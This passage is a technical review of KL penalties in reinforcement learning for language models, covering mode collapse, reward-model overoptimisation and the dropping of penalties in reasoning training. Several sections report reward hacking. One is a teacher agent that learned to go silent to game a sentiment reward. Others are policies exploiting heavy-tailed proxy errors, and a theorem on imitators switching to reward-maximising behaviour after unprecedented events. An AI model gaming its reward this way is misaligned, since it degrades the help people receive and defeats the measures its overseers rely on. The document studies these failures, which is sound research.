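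Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tree that has two branches. The left branch always earns 0.1. On the right branch, the reference policy has a 5% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns 0. The average reward is 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right, so a method that uses averages goes left more often. But a policy that can also improve its later choices should go right and then pick the path that earns 1. If the reference policy takes the two branches equally often and β is 0.1, the soft values are 0.1 for the left and 0.70 for the right. The optimal policy then goes right 99.8% of the time, while the method based on averages goes left 62% of the time. As β falls towards zero, the expected reward approaches 0.1 under that method and 1 under the optimal policy.

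The Q♯ algorithm only has to learn the distribution of final rewards when the reference model completes a given prefix. This is an ordinary supervised learning problem with a fixed target, whereas Q-learning estimates one value from another. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the network predicts the probability q that the reference will finish correctly. The desirability is then q × exp(1/β) + 1 − q, so the same trained network works for any β. To collect data, the procedure starts a response with the current guided model, switches to the reference at a random point and records the final reward. This trains the network on prefixes that the guided model reaches.

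Zhou and colleagues tested it on primary-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). They used a 1-billion-parameter network to guide 8-billion-parameter Llama models, with β = 0.1.

| Model and test | Accuracy, reference alone | Accuracy, average reward | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, average reward | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
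| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Using the correct value added only 0.6 to 2.2 points of accuracy, or at most 11 more correct answers on the 500 MATH problems. The clearer benefit was that the divergence was less than half as large. The small network also guided the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, raising its accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

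In the graph task, several paths lead out from a central node and only one reaches the goal. A model pretrained on next-token prediction learns to pick the first step at random and then follow that path to its end, so with five paths it is right a fifth of the time. REINFORCE did no better, while both value-guided methods came close to perfect accuracy. The averages are enough here because the reference's completions already show which first step leads to the goal.

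### How much variety the optimum keeps

Researchers disagree about whether the penalised objective preserves variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the optimal policy gives some probability to everything the reference allows, and concludes that it cannot collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from the same formula that it often will. They compare the optimal probabilities of two responses:

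log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( p(y₁)/p(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

At β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses that are equally probable under the reference makes the better one e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as probable at the optimum. The other response keeps a positive probability but will almost never be sampled. So when β is small and rewards vary, the claim that the optimum cannot collapse is true only in a sense that has no practical importance.

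Ties are common in training on maths and code, where a program checks the answer and every correct response earns 1. Without a penalty, the objective doesn't distinguish between a model that spreads its probability over many correct solutions and one that always gives the same one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that moving all the probability to one of several tied responses is optimal. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that training does this in a simple setting with several good answers and one bad one. With small enough steps, REINFORCE ends up giving a single answer with probability 1, as does GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. A correct answer that happens to be sampled early becomes more probable, so it is more likely to be sampled and rewarded again.

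The KL penalty breaks the tie. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β falls towards zero, the optimal policy approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference with every incorrect response removed and the rest rescaled. Of all the policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest divergence from the reference. If the reference is correct with probability A, the optimal policy is correct with probability

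μ = A exp(1/β) / ( A exp(1/β) + 1 − A )

A model that starts at 10% accuracy needs a β of 0.23 to reach 90%, while one that starts at 50% needs 0.45. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the target μ and calculating β from it. The formula also implies that the same β has very different effects on easy and hard problems. With a β of 0.23, accuracy rises to 99% on a problem that the reference model solves half the time, but only to 44% on one that it solves 1% of the time.

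The filtered model keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to the common ones, however small β is. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers, in most cases 1, which the original model preferred.

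The formula doesn't fully account for this result. At the optimum, the original ratio of 1s to 2s survives, so the less probable of two equally rewarded answers can't win. The runs that settled on 2 must have got there through the training process. Dymetman cites several studies of another widely reported symptom, in which models trained with automatic checks solve fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts at each. The formula doesn't fully account for this either, because the optimal policy is more likely than the reference to solve each training problem, however many attempts both get. A decline below the base model must come from training that falls short of the optimum, or from poor transfer to new problems.

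Dymetman attributes this to the network often being unable to represent the filtered model. Producing the first token in the right proportions requires z, the probability that each opening ends in a correct answer. For a hard problem, computing z may be nearly as difficult as solving the problem. Memorising one correct response is easier. When β is small, any gain in correctness outweighs the penalty for lost variety, so optimisation favours the memorised response.

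He demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, which are correct if the first token equals the last. The reference is correct 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when choosing the third. With β = 0.2, the optimised policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences made of one repeated token. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one sequence, although the filtered model gives about half its probability to the six correct sequences that contain two different tokens. Gradient ascent also led to collapse at small β when the policy could see both earlier tokens and so could represent the filtered model exactly, which shows that limited capacity is not the only cause.

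Researchers also disagree about the direction of the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes mode collapse to methods that minimise KL(π||π*), which tolerate missing some of the target's common outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same target in either direction. Both are right under their own assumptions, but the direction matters for Dymetman's restricted policy. The version that minimised the divergence of the filtered model from the policy kept its variety but was correct only 39% of the time, barely better than the reference, so a model this limited had to give up either variety or correctness.

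*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in training. Diversity kept falling without a KL penalty. The penalty preserved some diversity when the base model was already capable, but it lowered training accuracy and could hinder a weak model's learning.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead changes the reward. It divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, so a common outcome gains less than a rare one from the same reward. Each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its reward, and the KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

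GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which gives rare good responses a bonus. Among the sampled responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, the algorithm finds the one that the reference considers most probable. It then replaces the reward of every other good response y with

r(best known) + β × log( p(best known)/p(y) )

where "best known" is that most probable response. If the reference gives it probability 0.4 and gives another good response 0.1, then at β = 0.5 the second receives a bonus of 0.69. This exactly cancels the reference's preference, and the two become equally probable at the optimum.

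In the task with two numbers, many MARA runs produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. In a test on creative questions, a second reward model, not used in training, gave MARA's responses an average score of 1.45, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.17 for the untrained model. MARA's responses to a question fell into 4.14 distinct groups on average, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model, but these differences are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.25. A version of MARA with the KL divergence reversed did better on both measures, with an average score of 1.60 and 4.62 groups. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more distinct high-scoring molecules than a successor to the method of Olivecrona and colleagues, although the molecules were no more varied in their overall structure.

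The bonus removes the reference's influence among responses whose reward is above the threshold, so MARA's target gives an awkward or bizarre response the same probability as a natural one. That is harmless when a program can verify the answer, but with a learned reward model, a nonsensical response that happens to score well would become as probable as the best genuine one.

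## How well the anchor restrains reward maximisation, and why some training drops it

A KL penalty depends only on how far a policy has moved from its reference, so it penalises an improvement as much as an exploit that is equally improbable under the reference. To test whether the penalty still keeps an imperfect reward from doing harm, researchers need to compare the proxy reward, which the model trains on, with the true reward. Human ratings are too expensive for so many measurements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses and used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then tracked the gold and proxy scores as language models trained against the proxies.

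### How far optimisation can go before it does harm

The proxy score kept rising during training, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under PPO followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

where the starting policy scores 0, and a and b depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 after 20 nats and is back to zero at 148 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises it to 3.1. More comparisons helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance at any size.

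Random error in the proxy would not make the true reward fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of every gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in the true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to proxies failing on responses unlike their training data. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but worse beyond a certain length.

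They then trained a policy with several penalty strengths. The gold score at any given divergence was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, which they compare to stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, widening the gap between apparent and real reward. They ran all their other experiments without a penalty. They caution that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. It is compatible with the poor results InstructGPT's developers got without a penalty, since an unpenalised run of fixed length can go further past the peak in real reward.

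Divergence is a poor way to compare how much optimisation different methods have done. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. Policies of different sizes, however, reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence, whether they had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters.

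The curve also gives an estimate of how much new human comparisons would help. If a and b stay the same each time the reward model is retrained, and distances d add up, then splitting training into k rounds adds b × d × ln k to the final gold score. In the example with b = 0.4, four rounds would raise the score at 20 nats from 1.79 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and Ziegler and colleagues had earlier found much smaller benefits from retraining.

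Later work found the same curve in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the outputs of models trained with DPO and related methods. The curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not fix the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the divergence at the peak as dependent on the number of human comparisons, and examines how large a KL budget a given number of comparisons justifies.

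### Rare responses with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

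Suppose that under the reference the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. An error above 10,000 then has a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this probability to 0.001, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a divergence of

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats

The average error above 10,000 is 15,000, so the proxy reward rises by 15. Since 999 responses in 1,000 are as before, true quality barely changes unless the remaining one is extraordinarily good or bad. Raising the threshold to a million and lowering the probability to 0.00001 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If rewards were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the average reward by only 0.2.

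The proof applies to text generation because each token leads to exactly one new prefix and the score depends only on the finished response. It shows that such policies exist but does not establish that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing. They are more concerned about capping divergence or using a controller to hold it near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. Once the policy reaches the cap or target and its proxy reward is already large, it gains more reward by making the exploits more extreme than by improving ordinary responses.

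They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text written by a chat model were approximately normal. A search for high-scoring strings also found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward.

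This leaves Gao and colleagues' results unexplained, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. They give an example in which quality is normally distributed and the proxy has random errors only for responses of middling quality. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. But the highest scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for those scores does not improve quality.

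A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 0.001 of the probability can add no more than 0.001 to the average. But bounding can cause problems when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program has no incentive to stop a large loss from becoming enormous if both get the same reward.

### What an imitative reference cannot rule out

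Even with a bounded reward, staying close to a language model does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which people never perform a certain harmful act, but their imitator assigns it a probability of 1% because the data cannot exclude it. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people. Pretraining does not prevent this, because it reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, of the people from the imitator.

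Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator, a Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. For every hypothesis there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. The second program is longer only by the code that recognises the event and searches for high reward. If that code takes 20 bits, the imitator has to give the switch a probability of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. A policy that always switches then has a divergence of at most 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty for that divergence is only 0.28 units of reward.

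A real program of this kind would be far longer than 20 bits. At 1,000 bits, the limit is 693 nats, which is enormous for one response but small for an agent that takes a million actions, because the divergence does not grow after the switch. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

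The argument holds only if the policy is capable enough to find the high-reward behaviour, that behaviour has a short description, and near-maximal reward is undesirable. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic. They regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and infer that better predictors could become less reliable anchors.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference. When they tried a fixed KL penalty, it either kept the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a good strategy, so they instead gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

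With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and once a conversation has fallen silent, Mixtral predicts more silence. The agent therefore used most of its budget in the first few turns. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence but could not ensure it. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. It preferred the 10-nat agent's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 82%.

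In a direct comparison of the two budgets, the trained model pursued its reward less under the smaller one, which anchors it more tightly, but its teaching was still much worse than before. The comparison covers three runs with the larger budget and three with the smaller, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth that had learned too little. It measures the pursuit of one reward within a short conversation, so it doesn't show whether the penalty strength affects how persistently a model pursues goals in other settings.

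Cohen and colleagues argue that the silent agent is further from the training data than from Mixtral. A divergence of 10 nats would allow behaviour found in about one conversation in 22,000, and they doubt that even that small a share of real teachers would answer a shy student with repeated silence. Their argument rests on a guess about the data, and text collected from the web may contain many broken transcripts.

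One proposed remedy is a reference that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis about the people being imitated. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the reference gives it 0, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference can take it. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and the remaining probability goes to asking a human for help. If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, a policy within a given KL divergence of this reference is also within that divergence of the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this reference for a language model, and the agent might ask for help often or lose some of its ability.

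### Long reasoning and checkable answers

From 2025, developers trained language models to write long chains of reasoning before answering, with a program checking the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with GRPO. For R1-Zero, a version trained without example solutions, β was 0.001, and the latest policy replaced the reference every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so it used 26 references. As in relative entropy policy search, the penalty limited how far the policy moved from each reference, but not how far it moved overall. DeepSeek says it renewed the reference because a policy can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and renewal balances exploration against stability. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

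DeepSeek also objected to PPO's practice of subtracting the penalty from the reward at each token, because this can discourage long answers. Suppose a policy diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats per token. A 1,000-token response has a total divergence of 10 nats, and a 10,000-token response has 100. At a β of 0.02, the penalties are 0.2 and 2, and the second exceeds the reward of 1 for a correct answer. GRPO instead puts its penalty directly into the training loss.

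In GRPO, thes​trength of a given β relative to the reward varies from question to question. The algorithm generates a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half of 16 responses are correct, the gap in normalised reward between a correct and an incorrect response is 2. If only one is correct, the gap is 4.1, so the same β is about half as strong relative to the reward.

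DeepSeek did not rely on the penalty to prevent reward hacking. For reasoning tasks it avoided learned reward models, which it had found vulnerable to hacking in large-scale training. It used them to make the final R1 model helpful and harmless, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to hacking. Gao and colleagues had compared the penalty to this kind of early stopping.

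*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO, removes the KL term and keeps only the clipping that limits each update. As Dymetman summarises the reasoning behind such changes, the penalty is too conservative for long chains of thought. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, also follows DAPO in removing the term. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, calls the removal common practice and says it allows less restricted updates and did not lead to overoptimisation or instability. Removing the term also saves computation, since DeepSeek's system had to load the reference model and run it on every generated response. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which trains models to carry out tasks as agents, lists neither KL control nor an entropy bonus.

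NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept a small penalty. It argues that the case for removal applies mainly to base models that have not yet learned to reason, because they need to change a great deal. Its training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent chains of reasoning. In its comparison, GRPO without a penalty quickly lost entropy, and the outputs became too alike to learn from. A penalty with β = 0.0001 and DAPO's looser upper limit on clipping each reduced the loss of entropy, and the final recipe combined them.

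As training went on, the KL penalty came to dominate the loss and updates shrank. In some runs, scores on programming problems fell suddenly or the divergence spiked. The researchers then replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy, and training recovered. But they also reset the optimiser's internal state each time, so the recovery may not have come from the new reference.

Two studies from 2026 complicate the idea that checkable rewards make the KL penalty unnecessary. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* uses a KL term on tasks with checkable answers but omits it from its main results on tasks without them, where a guard against unreliable rewards would be expected to matter more. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without a penalty collapsed when the only reward came at the end of the sequence, and its error grew during training. But these models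 were trained from scratch, so they had no pretrained reference. The penalty instead measured divergence from the policy that had generated the current data, and it stabilised repeated updates on the same batch.

| Training | Penalty strength | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Latest policy, renewed every 400 steps |
| *DAPO*, *UloRL*, *Olmo 3*, *OpenThoughts-Agent* | None | None |
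| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | Recent policy, renewed when training stalls or degrades |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO trained from scratch | 0.04 | Policy that generated the current data |

Checkable rewards remove the danger of heavy-tailed errors described above, because a score of 0 or 1 is bounded. Bounding the reward does not protect against the failure in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which already assumes a reward between 0 and 1. A program that checks answers can also reward the wrong thing if its tests are incomplete.

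### A penalty with the wrong gradient

The choice between keeping and dropping the penalty also depends on what the penalty computes. The usual estimate at each token is the log ratio of policy to reference, log(π/p). GRPO, as DeepSeek used it, has

p/π − log(p/π) − 1

which has the same average but is never negative. A token whose log ratio is 0.69 gets 0.19, and one whose log ratio is −0.69 gets 0.31.

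Both estimates measure the divergence correctly, but training uses its gradient. When GRPO's estimate is part of the loss, the program differentiates it with the sampled tokens held fixed, which leaves out the effect of the policy on which tokens are sampled. For each sampled token this gives (1 − p/π) ∇ log π. Over tokens sampled from the policy, the ∇ log π term averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. This leaves −Σ p ∇ log π, which is the gradient of KL(p||π), the divergence with its arguments reversed.

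GRPO's penalty therefore mainly discourages the policy from dropping outputs that the reference produces often, and it guards much less against exploits. If the policy gives half its probability to an exploit that the reference produces once in a thousand tries, KL(p||π) is only 0.69 nats, while KL(π||p) is 2.8.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared the versions by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 150 steps with β = 0.1. Every version with a correct gradient did better than GRPO's, both on mathematics and on other tasks. Subtracting the simple log ratio from the reward, as earlier RLHF did, worked best on mathematics. This β is 100 times DeepSeek's, so the difference probably matters less at the smaller values now common. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO's estimate also lacks the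 weight needed to correct for responses that come from an older policy. So if a model trains well without GRPO's usual penalty, that does not show how it would have trained with a correctly computed one.

### Staying close without a penalty

Dropping the penalty may matter less if reinforcement learning keeps a model near its starting point anyway. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO without a KL term to supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They then tested abilities unrelated to the new task. As accuracy on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning eroded them. The difference was largest in mathematics.

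The best predictor of forgetting was KL(p||π), measured on the new task, where p is the original model. In a small image-recognition experiment, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL(π||p) and at most 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. Lambert quotes the 96% as a general result, but the figure for the language models was 71%. GRPO's usual penalty follows the gradient of KL(p||π), so it may be better suited to preventing forgetting than to preventing exploits.

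Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference between the methods by pointing out that reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer half the time, correct answer A 40% of the time and correct answer B 10% of the time. Discarding the wrong answers leaves A at 80% and B at 20%, with a divergence from the original model of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Fine-tuning on examples that all use B achieves the same perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

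Two experiments support this explanation. Lai and colleagues had attributed the advantage to learning from wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning does not use. But a version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that included wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's outputs, and supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

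They also proved that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under regularity conditions, policy-gradient training reaches the correct policy closest to its starting point. The proof treats each update as discarding the wrong answers and refitting the model to the rest. Ordinary gradient ascent can instead end in the mode collapse described in the previous section. In the example, A would then have all the probability, at a divergence of 0.92 nats instead of the minimum of 0.69.

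Evidence from longer training is less favourable. DeepSeek replaced its reference because the policy could diverge far from it over thousands of steps, and NVIDIA's runs had sudden spikes in divergence even with a small penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models, or reinforcement learning on data from older policies. They also studied the loss of old abilities when the reward was task success, which is a different problem from exploiting a faulty reward. Most of the policies Gao and colleagues trained learned from their own outputs without a KL penalty, and they still overoptimised the proxy.
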